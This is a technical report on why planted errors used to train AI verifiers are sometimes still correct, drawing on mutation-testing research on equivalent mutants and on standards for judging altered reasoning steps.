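# Synthetic errors that are actually correct, and their effect on training AI verifiers

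## How verifiers are trained on planted errors

A verifier is a model trained to judge whether a piece of work, or one step of it, is correct. Developers often train verifiers on correct work that they have altered on purpose and labelled wrong, but the label is mistaken if the altered work is still correct. For example, Python's `find` method returns the position of one string inside another, or -1 if it does not occur there. A programmer can check that the text `x` does not contain `y` by writing `if x.find(y) == -1`. Changing `==` to `<=` makes the condition hold for -1 and for anything lower, but `find` never returns anything lower than -1, so the two versions behave the same on every input.

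BugLab, a bug-finding system from Microsoft Research, treated code changes as bugs even when they did not affect the program's behavior. Software testers call a program changed in this way an equivalent mutant. In a training set it is a mislabeled negative, meaning correct code labeled as incorrect. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) reports that, as a result of training on such examples, the detector proposed to "repair" `<= -1` to `== -1` in real Python packages.

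### What verifiers are for

The simplest use of a verifier is to rank solutions. In best-of-N, a language model writes several solutions to one problem, the verifier scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Weighted majority voting adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. If the verifier scores single steps, the system also needs a rule for combining the step scores into one number. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the lowest, last and average step scores and found that the lowest worked best overall. Suppose the steps of a four-step solution score 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.95. The average is 0.75, but the lowest score is 0.2. If the third step is actually correct, this single false rejection (judging correct work wrong) makes a sound solution very unlikely to be selected.

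Verifiers also supply rewards in training. The developer lets a model generate answers and adjusts it towards those that score well, so the verifier's mistakes affect what the model learns. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, accept some false alarms in training because they care more about catching mistakes there. They hold a reviewer whose comments go to people to a stricter standard. A comment is worth making if the chance that it is right, times the harm it would prevent, outweighs the effort of checking it plus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. Even a low false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms at the scale of OpenAI's automated code reviewer, which by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day.

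Researchers want such a reviewer because much of the training of language models relies on people rating the output, which stops working once the raters can no longer spot the mistakes. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge work they could not check alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add in *FindTheFlaws* that a correct verdict is not enough for this purpose. If an overseer rejects a flawed solution without finding the actual flaw, there is less reason to expect the next verdict to be right.

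Verifiers differ in how much they report. An outcome verifier judges only the end result. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which also shows where the solution went wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on competition mathematics, using step labels from human annotators, and found that process supervision produced much more reliable reward models. A critic writes its objections in prose so that a person can check them. Several process reward models, including the one in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), also write an analysis of a step before giving a verdict on it, so the distinction between process reward models and critics is not sharp.

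### Why developers manufacture errors

A verifier needs labelled examples of wrong work to learn what it looks like. People can supply the labels, but this takes time and money. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers with a median of five years' Python experience to review model-written code. The median review took around fifty minutes, even though most of the code was quite short.

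Natural errors are plentiful but unlabeled. Allamanis and colleagues searched the accessible repositories of 285,000 Python packages for small bugs that programmers had later fixed, and had 2,374 left after filtering by hand. By planting bugs at random, they built a training set of a million functions.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out a further imbalance in reasoning data. Correct steps can outnumber incorrect ones even in a wrong solution, because many steps are fine until the decisive mistake. Zeng and colleagues had a language model label 487,380 steps from 84,098 solutions, and it marked 47,163 of them as wrong, just under one in ten. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, so each solution could contribute at most one. When they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the model on only 83% of the solutions it had passed and 70% of those it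 had faulted.

A planted error is a change intended to make correct work wrong. Planting errors seems to avoid all of these problems, because whoever makes the change knows where it is and what kind of mistake it imitates, and can make as many as the verifier's training requires.

### Ways of planting an error

The easiest way to plant errors is to edit code by rule. BugLab's rules swap one variable for another, exchange two arguments of a function call, replace an operator, or change a small number or a truth value. Even the short function that Allamanis and colleagues use to illustrate the rules allows 63 such edits. The rules are based on the code's form, not its purpose. Many numbers in a program are default settings, such as how often to retry a network request, and changing them does not create a bug. Most of the false alarms from BugLab's detector on real packages involved numbers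 and other literal values, and only 19 of the 1,000 warnings that the researchers inspected pointed to real bugs.

Errors can be planted by rule more carefully when the material is formal. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start from a verified chain of symbolic logic and corrupt one step. They recompute every later step as though the corrupted one were true, and check that the corrupted step does not follow from the steps before it. They translate the chain into ordinary language only after this check.

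A language model can plant errors in any subject, with no formal system to lean on. Zeng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, complete correct solutions to college-level questions in fields from law to biology, and asked it to rewrite one step at a point where the reasoning could naturally go astray. Each prompt offered two error types, drawn at random from a list of five:

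- a contradiction of an earlier step
- irrelevant information
- a false statement of fact
- a false assumption about the question
- a misreading of the information given

The model also had to explain why its new step was an error. This produced 73,829 steps labelled incorrect. The labels were based on the instruction to write an error and on the same model's explanation. Adding these steps to the training data did not significantly improve the verifier, although it brought some further gain with weighted majority voting in subjects far from mathematics.

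Models told to plant a bug do not always do so. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) reports that models asked to rewrite a whole program with a bug added returned it unchanged in many cases. Unless someone filters these programs out, correct code is mislabeled as buggy. When GPT-4 planted bugs for an earlier benchmark, it sometimes added a comment pointing out the bug. A verifier trained on such code can learn to detect the comment instead of the bug.

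### CriticGPT and the one-in-three rule

OpenAI used people to plant bugs for training CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family that wrote critiques of code, which McAleese and colleagues presented in June 2024. Most of its training data came from a procedure that OpenAI called tampering. Contractors took answers that ChatGPT had written, edited subtle bugs into them, and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. To verify that a bug was hard to find, they ran the current critic on the tampered code three times, and it was supposed to miss the bug at least once. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but checking bugs against the critic as they were collected made them noticeably subtler. The company updated the critic twice during collection, so some of the later bugs were checked against an early version of CriticGPT.

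The same contractor then ranked three model-written critiques alongside the description of the bug. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, then used the reward model to train the critic. The planted bug gave the contractors something definite to look for, and they agreed more often about which critique was better when the code contained a known bug. Critics trained without tampered code did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. The finished system performed reasonably well outside its training data. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

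Planting bugs had drawbacks. The planted bugs were more severe than natural ones and harder for people to find, and CriticGPT learned to overlook kinds of error that were rare among them. Trębacz and colleagues, describing OpenAI's later code reviewer, write that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice"; the newer system can run code and search the whole repository. The one-in-three rule matters more for this report. It tests whether a bug is subtle, and a harmless edit can easily pass it because an accurate critic has nothing to report. Contractors judged for themselves whether an edit did any damage.

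### Generators that compete with the verifier

McAleese and colleagues left training models to insert bugs for future work. BugLab had already partly done this by training one model, the selector, to choose which rule-based edit to make. Training favoured the edits that a second model, the detector, found hardest to locate and repair. Over six days of training, the accuracy of a separate, fixed detector on the selector's examples fell from 64.2% to 60.5%. Some of that decline may reflect better bugs, but selecting for missed errors is risky because the objective does not distinguish a subtle bug from an edit that breaks nothing.

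Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, put a price on the harmless edit. Their generator rewrites a step of a correct mathematical solution. It earns +1 if the new step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the verifier catches it, and -1 if the step is still correct. A rule-based program decides which case applies by comparing the new step with the original. (*SPC* (2025) stages a similar contest between a critic and a "sneaky generator".)

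One of their examples shows how the errors change during training. The problem is to find the probability of a 2 on the second roll of a die with the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all odd numbers on the die double; if it is even, all even numbers halve. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it correctly calculated the probability of a 2 as 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then took the unweighted average, 1/4. An odd first roll has probability 1/3 and an even one 2/3, so the answer is 1/3 × 2/6 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9. The arithmetic in the planted step is correct, so a verifier that checks only arithmetic will accept it.

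### Labels from sampled continuations

Developers can also get step labels without planting errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which a model is given a solution up to a certain step and completes it eight times. A hard label marks the step correct if at least one completion reaches the known right answer, while a soft label records the share that do.

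Such a label measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that step, not whether the step is correct. If each continuation has a chance *p* of reaching the right answer, all eight fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁸. On a hard problem, *p* might be 0.1 even after a correct step, so the step would be labeled "wrong" 43% of the time. A bad step from which the model recovers one time in ten would likewise be labeled "correct" 57% of the time. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature uses the term "process reward model" both for models that score steps and for models that predict final success.

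Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained one model on 860,000 examples labelled by continuation and another on 264,000 labelled by people. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, the model trained on human labels scored 56.5 and the other scored 40.1. The score combines accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions.

### Changed, therefore wrong

A planted label depends on how an editor changed a step, whereas a continuation label depends on what a model does after the step. The planted label avoids the solver's noise only if the edit actually made the step wrong, and some methods test for this. In *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, an injected bug counts only if it makes a prescribed test command fail, and the agent that plants the bug may run the command at most three times. Chi and Wang check what follows from the earlier steps,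 and Juneja and colleagues use a rule-based comparison.

In the GPRM pipeline, the assigned label can override the teacher model's judgment. The teacher, a large model, injects an error of a chosen type into a step, carries its effect through the rest of the solution, and then writes an analysis of the altered step. If its judgment disagrees with the label, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues prompt it to correct itself and analyse the step again so that the two agree. This makes sense if the teacher has overlooked a real mistake, but it would get the same instruction if it had rightly found the altered step still correct. The verifier would then train on a reasoned argument for a false verdict.

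An edit to correct work can leave it correct, because there is usually more than one correct way to write a program or a step of an argument. For example, changing `== -1` to `<= -1` makes no difference if the value can never be less than -1. All methods of planting errors nonetheless start by assuming that the edit made the work wrong, whether or not they check afterward.

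## Equivalent mutants in program testing

Since the 1970s, software testers have planted errors in working programs to find out how good a set of tests is. If someone breaks a program on purpose and every test still passes, the tests would probably miss an accidental mistake of the same kind. This inference fails if the edit did not break anything, so testers had to work out which edits are harmless, how common they are and whether a machine can find them.

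### How mutation testing works

Mutation testing starts with a program that passes all its tests. A tool applies mutation operators, which are rules for small edits such as replacing `+` with `-`. Each edit produces a separate copy of the program, called a mutant, and the tool runs the tests on every mutant. A test kills a mutant if it fails on that mutant. Mutants that no test kills are survivors, and the tester tries to write new tests that kill them.

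The Java statement `return a < b ? a : b;` returns `a` if `a` is less than `b` and `b` otherwise, so it gives the smaller of two numbers. If the only test checks that the inputs 1 and 2 give 1, a mutant that always returns `a` survives, which shows that the tester never put the smaller number second. A test with the inputs 2 and 1 kills it. Another mutant replaces `<` with `<=`. The two conditions differ only when `a` and `b` are equal, and then both versions return the same value, so no test can kill this mutant.

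Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace the idea of mutation testing to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971, and the field to papers from the late 1970s. Passing a finite set of tests does not prove that a program is correct on all inputs, so the field's founders wanted a conclusion that testing could support. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, assumed that a competent programmer writes a program that is either correct or close to a correct one. Under this assumption, the tests only have to rule out the nearby alternatives, and each killed mutant is one alternative ruled out. An equivalent mutant does not need ruling out because it computes the same thing as the original.

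The method also relies on the coupling effect, a term from *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). Tests that expose simple errors often expose much more complex ones too. Budd and colleagues tried to defeat their own system for the programming language Fortran. An expert who knew of 25 errors in 11 programs looked for test data that would kill all the mutants and still leave the errors hidden. He failed for 20 of the 25. Tests that only run every branch of the code would have been sure to catch just 8.

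### What makes a mutant equivalent

A mutant is equivalent if it produces the same output as the original program on every input. This definition doesn't specify what counts as output. For example, a mutant might return the same values as the original but take ten times as long. *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (Kushigian, Kaufman et al., 2024) calls a mutant equivalent if no test can distinguish it from the original through the parts of the program that other code can normally use. This excludes tests that measure time or use special tools to inspect private data.

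A mutant is equivalent if it always behaves the same as the original program, but a mutant that behaves differently may still do the task correctly. For example, if a function may return any of several equally short routes, a mutant that returns a different one is correct but not equivalent. The share of equivalent mutants is therefore only a lower limit on the share of harmless edits to correct code.

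A test kills a mutant only if it reaches the changed code, the change alters the program's state (a stored value or the path of execution), and that difference propagates to an output the test can check. A mutant is equivalent if no input meets all three conditions.

The example that Jia and Harman give is a loop whose condition changes from "less than" to "not equal":

```java
for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++) {   // mutant: i != 10
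    sum += prices[i];
}
```

The variable `i` starts at 0 and rises by one each time. Both conditions are true for the values 0 to 9 and false at 10, so both loops stop there. The conditions give different results only above 10, which `i` never reaches. Tests run the changed code but cannot make the mutant's state differ from the original's. The equivalence depends on the rest of the loop. If `i` rose by three each time, it would go from 9 to 12, where the original would stop and the mutant would continue.

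Kushigian and colleagues describe a change in code that never runs:

```java
final boolean DEBUG = false;
if (DEBUG) {
    gap = 1.0;                   // mutant: gap = 0.0
}
```

`DEBUG` is declared `final`, so it cannot change later. The program therefore skips the assignment on every input, and no test can reach the edit.

In another of their examples, the program overwrites the changed value before using it:

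```java
int code = 0;                    // mutant: int code = 1
code = hash();
```

After the first line, the original holds 0 and the mutant holds 1, so the state differs. The second line replaces both values with the result of `hash()`. That function cannot read `code`, which is local to the code shown here, so the difference never propagates. Some testers use a weaker standard. Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues (2017), in *Mutation Testing Advances*, explain that a test kills a mutant "weakly" if the state differs immediately after the changed code runs. By that standard, any test that runs these lines kills the mutant, even though the mutant's output is always right.

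### Why no algorithm can find them all

Suppose a tool could decide for any program and any mutant whether the two are equivalent. Take two arbitrary programs, A and B, and combine them into a third:

```text
if true then return A(x) else return B(x)
```

Changing `true` to `false` in the program `if true then A else B` produces a mutant that computes B instead of A. This mutant is equivalent to the original exactly when A and B give the same output on every input, so a tool that could detect every equivalent mutant could also decide whether any two programs are equivalent.

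No algorithm can always decide whether two programs are equivalent. Suppose program A returns 0 for every whole number x, while program B runs some third program for x steps, then returns 1 if it has finished and 0 if not. A and B are equivalent exactly when the third program never finishes. An algorithm that could always decide whether A and B are equivalent would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. *Equivalent, Redundant, Trivial and Stubborn Mutants* (2016) reaches the same conclusion from Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute.

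Budd and colleagues concluded that, for ordinary programming languages, no method can always generate tests that kill every non-equivalent mutant. Any mutant that survived such tests would have to be equivalent, so the method would also decide equivalence, which is undecidable for these languages.

Showing that a mutant is equivalent is harder than showing that it is killable. Trying one input after another will eventually kill any killable mutant, provided both programs always finish. But if the mutant is equivalent, the search never ends, and no number of passed tests can prove equivalence.

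Because equivalence is undecidable, no tool can correctly classify every mutant of every program, but a tool that detects some equivalent mutants is still useful. It can safely report that `x + 0` and `x - 0` are the same for any integer `x`, and give no verdict when it finds no proof. Madeyski, Orzeszyna and colleagues (2013) note in *Overcoming the Equivalent Mutant Problem* that such detectors never label a non-equivalent mutant as equivalent, but can never find all the equivalent ones.

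Equivalence becomes decidable in sufficiently restricted languages. Budd and colleagues studied LISP programs that only take lists apart and join the pieces in a new order. If all the elements of the input are different, the output shows where each piece came from. If two such programs have no redundant steps and agree on one input of this kind, they agree on every input for which both are defined. Budd and colleagues conceded that programmers would find languages this limited "rather unnatural".

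### Stubborn and duplicate mutants

A mutant may also survive because the tests are not good enough. Suppose a shop offers free delivery if `total > 100`, and a mutant changes this to `total >= 100`. Only an order of exactly 100 exposes the difference. Testers call a mutant stubborn if it is killable but hard to kill. Stubborn mutants are real bugs, so a test suite or verifier improves by learning to catch them. But test results don't distinguish them from equivalent mutants, since both have passed every test so far.

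In *A study of equivalent and stubborn mutation operators*, Yao, Harman and Jia (2014) analysed 1,230 equivalent and stubborn mutants by hand and found that, for operators that replace one comparison with another, the numbers of equivalent and stubborn mutants were highly correlated. A developer who tries to plant subtle errors by picking the operators that produce the most stubborn mutants is therefore likely to get many harmless edits as well.

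Duplicate mutants are equivalent to each other but not to the original. In the function that returns the smaller number, changing `<` to `>` and changing it to `>=` both produce a function that returns the larger one. Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations*, compiled large numbers of mutants and looked for identical compiled code. On average, they could discard 21% of C mutants and 5.4% of Java mutants as duplicates. Duplicates make a test suite look stronger than it is, because one test kills several mutants. In a verifier's training data, they repeat the same bug, but each is correctly labelled "wrong".

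### How common they are

Kushigian and colleagues estimated how often rule-based operators produce equivalent mutants in seven open-source Java projects. They generated mutants with the tool Major and ran each project's own tests. A killed mutant cannot be equivalent, so they sampled only mutants that had survived or that no test had reached. Four people judged the 1,992 sampled mutants by hand, and about 2% of the cases needed further discussion. They found 215 equivalent mutants, nearly 11% of the sample. The estimated rate among all mutants is much lower because the researchers weighted the results to account for the killed mutants they had excluded.

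Their figures for Gson, a library that converts Java objects to text and back, show how this works. Major generated 8,893 mutants, and the tests killed 6,141 of them. Another 1,764 survived although the tests ran the changed code. The judges examined 285 of these and found 67 equivalents, which implies about 415 in the whole group. No test ran the changed code in the remaining 988. The judges examined 58 of those and found 3 equivalents, which implies about 51 in that group. The estimated total is 466, or 5.24% of all Gson mutants.

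Gson had the highest rate of the seven projects. The lowest was 1.84% and the median was 2.97%. The study aimed for a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points per project, so the ranking means little, but rates of 10% or more look very unlikely for this tool and this kind of code.

Older sources give much higher figures. Jia and Harman report a range of 10% to 40%, and Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite 4% to 39%. Much of the spread depends on whether researchers divide by all mutants or only by those that survive the tests. Suppose 5 of 100 mutants are equivalent. If the tests kill 80 mutants, the 5 equivalents are a quarter of the survivors. If better tests kill 90, they are half, and if the tests kill every killable mutant, they are all of them. Schuler and Zeller (2010), in *(Un-)Covering Equivalent Mutants*,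 found that equivalent mutants made up 45% of undetected mutants but only 7.39% of all mutants. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports a similar gap for software that controls physical machinery, where researchers removed 17% to 22% of all mutants as equivalent in some studies and 42% of the survivors in another.

The share of mislabeled mutants in a verifier's training data depends on which mutants the developer keeps. If the developer keeps every mutant and labels them all "wrong", that share equals the proportion of equivalents among all mutants. Keeping only the mutants that the tests miss, because they seem more subtle, raises it to the proportion among survivors. Keeping only killed mutants removes the equivalents, but also any real bugs that the tests missed.

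The share of mutants that are equivalent also depends heavily on the choice of operators. Kintis and colleagues proved 5.7% of their Java mutants equivalent, and a single operator produced almost 95% of these. It inserts `++` or `--`, which raise or lower a variable by one. If it turns `return a` into `return a++`, the function still returns the old value of `a`, and nothing reads the new one. Kushigian and colleagues estimate that this operator produced over a third of all the mutants in that study, and that without it the equivalent share would have been 0.31%. Some older tools also had an operator that replaced expressions with their absolute value, which changes nothing if the expression is never negative. Modern tools have dropped it.

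Figures from automatic detectors are also lower limits, because a detector counts only the mutants it can prove equivalent. Kintis and colleagues proved 7.4% of mutants in C programs equivalent, using a method that found about 30% of the known equivalents in a hand-checked benchmark. If the method found the same share in the larger programs that gave the 7.4% figure, their true rate would be about a quarter, though the benchmark programs may not resemble them. Some high figures come from small samples. *The Impact of Equivalent Mutants* (Grün, Schuler and Zeller, 2009) reports 40%, based on 8 equivalents among 20 mutations in one program. Even if the 20 were a random sample, the true rate could be from about 20% to over 60%.

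### Which edits are harmless, and where

Whether an edit changes a program's behavior usually depends on the surrounding code. Changing `<` to `!=` makes no difference in a loop that counts up one at a time, but it can cause a serious bug elsewhere. Kushigian and colleagues therefore wrote ten rules that stop a mutation tool from generating a mutant where the context makes it equivalent. They applied the rules to nearly 1.2 million mutants from 19 projects and suppressed 8,776.

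| Context | Example of a harmless edit | Mutants suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees of the standard library | `list.size() == 0` becomes `list.size() <= 0` | 1,796 |
| Loop that counts up by one | `i < 10` becomes `i != 10` | 1,562 |
| Conditions that cannot both be true | "either holds" becomes "exactly one holds" | 1,488 |
| Shortcut in an equality check | Deleting "return true if both are the same object" | 1,078 |
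| Starting value that the program never reads | `int foo = 0` becomes `int foo = 1` | 863 |
| Expression with a fixed value | The constant `ZERO` becomes `0` | 487 |
| Algebraic identity | `x * 1` becomes `x / 1` | 484 |
| Unreachable code | Any edit inside `if (false)` | 460 |
| Superfluous jump | Deleting `return;` at the end of a method | 364 |
| Empty branches | Changing a condition that selects between two empty blocks | 194 |

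The most productive rule also covers Java's version of the `<= -1` edit that misled BugLab. The rules caught 63 of the 215 equivalents that the judges had found, or 29%, and flagged no killable mutant in that sample. The counts therefore cover only the equivalents that are easy to recognise. Two of the rules also rely on programmers following conventions. Java allows someone to write a collection whose size is negative, for example, although the researchers saw no such case.

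Of the 215 equivalent mutants, only 2% had an edit that the program could never reach. In 67%, the edit never changed the program's state, and in 31% it changed the state but the difference never reached an output. About a quarter were hard to recognise because the proof depended on objects that other parts of the program create and modify. For example, replacing `if (this.lexer != null)` with `if (true)` is harmless only if the rest of the class ensures that `lexer` always has a value.

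Tool designers can produce fewer equivalent mutants by making cruder edits. Changing `a < b` to `a >= b` reverses the condition for every pair of values, so almost any test that runs the line will detect the change. Changing it to `a != b` changes the result only when `a` is greater than `b`. The second edit is a better check of the tests, but it has no effect in a counting loop. The Java tool PIT makes the first edit but not the second. Kushigian and colleagues prefer to keep narrow edits like the second and block them only where they have no effect.

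### What it costs to judge one by hand

The judges in that study took five minutes per mutant on average, with a range from less than a minute to more than an hour, and more than 160 hours in total. Schuler and Zeller, who also wrote a test to kill each mutant they classed as non-equivalent, took about fourteen and a half minutes per mutant. Even at five minutes each, checking one edit in each of BugLab's million training functions would take about 83,000 hours.

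Researchers disagree about how much equivalent mutants matter for testing. In 2017, Kintis and colleagues called them the biggest barrier to wider use of mutation testing. Shu and colleagues cite more recent industry reports in which equivalent mutants were not the main obstacle. A tester can ignore a surviving mutant that looks pointless, but an equivalent mutant labelled "wrong" stays in a verifier's training data unless the developer removes it.

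People also misjudge whether mutants are equivalent. Kintis and colleagues cite a 1980 study by Allen Acree in which testers classified about 80% of mutants correctly. They mistook equivalent mutants for killable ones in 12% of cases, and killable mutants for equivalent ones in 8%. If people made the same mistakes when checking training data, they would leave some correct code labelled as wrong and discard some real bugs.

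## When a changed reasoning step is still correct

Acree's testers made mistakes when judging whether two programs were equivalent, but each question had a right answer, because two programs either give the same output on every input or do not. A sentence in a mathematical argument has no inputs to try, so anyone who rewrites one and labels the result "wrong" needs another criterion for correctness.

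### Four standards for one step

Suppose that two numbers have a sum of 10 and a product of 21, and the task is to find the sum of their squares. One solution has four steps:

1. The numbers are the roots of x² − 10x + 21 = 0.
2. This factors as (x − 3)(x − 7) = 0.
3. The numbers are 3 and 7.
4. The sum of their squares is 9 + 49 = 58.

A developer plants an error by rewriting step 3. There are at least four standards for deciding whether the new step is still correct:

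- Same meaning: it makes the same claim as the old step.
- Validity: it follows from the steps before it.
- Reachability: a solver can still get from it to the right answer.
- Compliance: it meets the stated requirements of the task.

Suppose the task also asks for correct working with no unnecessary steps. The standards then disagree about most rewrites of step 3:

| New step 3 | Same meaning | Validity | Reachability | Compliance |
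|---|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers are 7 and 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The numbers differ by 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The numbers are 3 and 7, the only whole numbers that add up to 10 | No | No | Yes | No |
| The numbers are 3 and −7 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Doubling the equation gives 2x² − 20x + 42 = 0 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The numbers are 4 and 6 | No | No | No | No |

"The numbers differ by 4" is true but makes a different claim. A solver can continue from it, because the sum of the squares is half of 10² + 4², which is 58. The remark about whole numbers is false, since 4 and 6 also add up to 10, but step 4 uses only the 3 and the 7. The step with 3 and −7 is also false, since they add up to −4, not 10, but squaring removes the minus sign, so step 4 still gives 58. Doubling the equation is valid but doesn't help solve the problem.

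If the developer labels all six rewrites "wrong", one of those labels is mistaken under the same-meaning standard, two under compliance, three under validity and five under reachability.

### Following from the earlier steps

Chi and Wang define validity formally for chains of symbolic logic. In their notation, step number *t* applies a rule to some supporting facts and reaches a conclusion, *c*ₜ. The prefix state, *P*ₜ, consists of the facts given at the start and everything that the steps before *t* have established. The step is prefix-valid if

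*P*ₜ ⊢ *c*ₜ

which means that the permitted rules lead from *P*ₜ to *c*ₜ. This definition accepts any sound step, whether or not it resembles the original one. Before planting most kinds of error, Chi and Wang check that the new conclusion is not derivable in this way, and they discard the example if it is.

The definition does not limit how long the derivation may be. In the example above, the given facts already imply that the answer is 58, so a solution consisting only of "the answer is 58" would be prefix-valid, though a teacher would say the argument is missing. For most purposes, validity needs a further condition, such as requiring each step to apply only one rule.

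One of Chi and Wang's examples, a chain of deductions about a pastry cook named Monkey Buns, depends on this condition. In the correct version, step 4 derives a fact, A, and step 5 uses A to derive B. The corrupted version leaves out A and goes straight to B. Chi and Wang label this a "missing prerequisite" error, but the prefix and the rules imply B in two moves instead of one, so the step is prefix-valid if a derivation can have any length. They use a different check for errors of this type, based on the order in which the steps depend on each other. The last two steps of the corrupted chain reach the same conclusions as the correct chain, including the target, that Monkey Buns never took over the family bakery.

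Chi and Wang nonetheless train their verifier to treat those last two steps as wrong. They label the first error and every step after it "wrong", on the grounds that the later steps rest on an invalid prefix. But by the definition, a step can follow from an earlier mistake. If step 3 gives the numbers as 3 and −7, then 9 + 49 = 58 follows from it.

But judging later steps by what follows from a false one causes another problem. The prefix now implies both that the numbers add up to 10 and that they add up to −4. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so every later step would be prefix-valid. Chi and Wang avoid this by judging validity from the original problem. A step they label "wrong" can therefore be either an invalid inference or a valid inference from a false premise, and the label alone doesn't give a verifier enough information to distinguish the two.

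### Reaching the right answer anyway

Reachability is also useless as a purely logical standard, because a false step that contradicts the given facts lets a solver derive any answer, right or wrong. A solver might also reach the right answer by noticing the mistake and going back. Developers therefore use sampled continuations, whose result depends on the model that writes them.

After a valid step, a model can still reach the right answer in principle, because the step only adds a consequence to the prefix. For example, after the quadratic equation is doubled, the model can still use the factored form in step 2. If a model fails after a valid step, it has either made a new mistake or been distracted.

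### Kinds of harmless change

Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, asked language models to plant bugs in short Python functions, then classified by hand some of the altered functions that had passed every test. Four of their classes cover changes they considered harmless, and one covers changes where the task description doesn't settle whether the result is wrong. All five have counterparts in changed reasoning steps. The table adds a sixth class, in which the original step was wrong and the change corrected it.

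| Kind of change | In code | In reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | Adding a comment that announces a bug, without changing the code | "7 and 3" instead of "3 and 7" |
| Different method, same result | Adding up 1 to `n` with `n * (n + 1) // 2` instead of a loop | Finding 58 as 10² − 2 × 21, without working out the two numbers |
| Matters only on excluded inputs | Giving wrong results for negative numbers when the task allows only positive ones | Writing √(x²) = x when x is a length |
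| No downstream effect | Changing a value that the program overwrites before reading | Adding a false remark that no later step uses |
| Status left open | Keeping the last value, not the first, when merged dictionaries share a key | Counting 0 as a natural number |
| Repair | Starting a search for the largest item at `items[0]` instead of 0 | Solving x² = 3x by factoring instead of dividing by x |

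*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to plant privacy bugs in Android apps. In some cases the model left the code unchanged and only added a comment, such as one saying that the code no longer checked whether a user was inactivated.

Kiele and colleagues count a mutant as equivalent if it behaves differently only on inputs that the task rules out. Similarly, replacing √(x²) with x is wrong for negative x but harmless if the task rules out negative values. Anyone checking such a change has to read the task as well as the two versions.

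A change that affects no later step can matter more in a written proof than in a program. A program's users never see a value that it overwrites, but a proof's readers see every line, so a false remark is part of the result even if the proof never relies on it. Such a change is harmless if only the final answer counts, but not if someone will learn from the reasoning.

It can also be hard to tell an open question from a real bug. Kiele and colleagues count it as ambiguous when a task asks for three dictionaries to be merged without saying which value to keep if they share a key. They count it as a real bug when a function that counts how often one string occurs in another goes wrong on an empty string. But the task, as they describe it, does not say how often an empty string occurs in a word either. Python's own `count` method returns 4 for "abc", which few people would guess. One person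 did all the sorting, and someone else could reasonably have called this case ambiguous too.

Repairs are easy to miss because they change the result. A search for the largest item that starts at 0 returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. Starting at the first item fixes this for any non-empty list. Similarly, dividing x² = 3x by x gives x = 3 and loses the solution x = 0, which factoring recovers. The repaired program is not equivalent to the original, so a filter that removes equivalent mutants will keep it. If the developer checks mutants against the original's output, the repair will fail on a list of negative numbers and so seem to be a bug. Only an oracle based on the task itself can show that the label is reversed.

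### Weak and strong mutation

Software testers have long had two standards for whether a mutant makes a difference. Howden (1982), in *Weak Mutation Testing and Completeness of Test Sets*, introduced the weaker one, under which a changed state is enough to kill a mutant. The strong standard requires a different final output. Mirian-Hosseinabadi (2024), in *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing*, works through a function that checks whether a number is even, shown here in a slightly simplified form:

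```java
boolean isEven(int x) {
    if (x < 0)
        x = 0 - x;               // mutant: x = 0
    return x % 2 == 0;
}
```

For the input −4, the original stores 4 and the mutant stores 0. Both are even, so both versions return `true`, and the test kills the mutant only weakly. For −3, the original stores 3 and returns `false`, while the mutant stores 0 and returns `true`, so the test also kills it strongly. The stored value differs for every negative input, but the output differs only for odd ones.

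Some mutants survive by both standards. Mirian-Hosseinabadi analyses another function, which finds the smaller of two numbers and begins by setting `minVal` to `A`. A mutant replaces the condition `B < A` on the next line with `B < minVal`. The state could differ only if `A` and `minVal` were unequal, but the previous line has made them equal. The two conditions are therefore equivalent at that point in the program, though not in general. Likewise, "the sum of the two numbers" and "10" are interchangeable in the example above, but not in most other problems.

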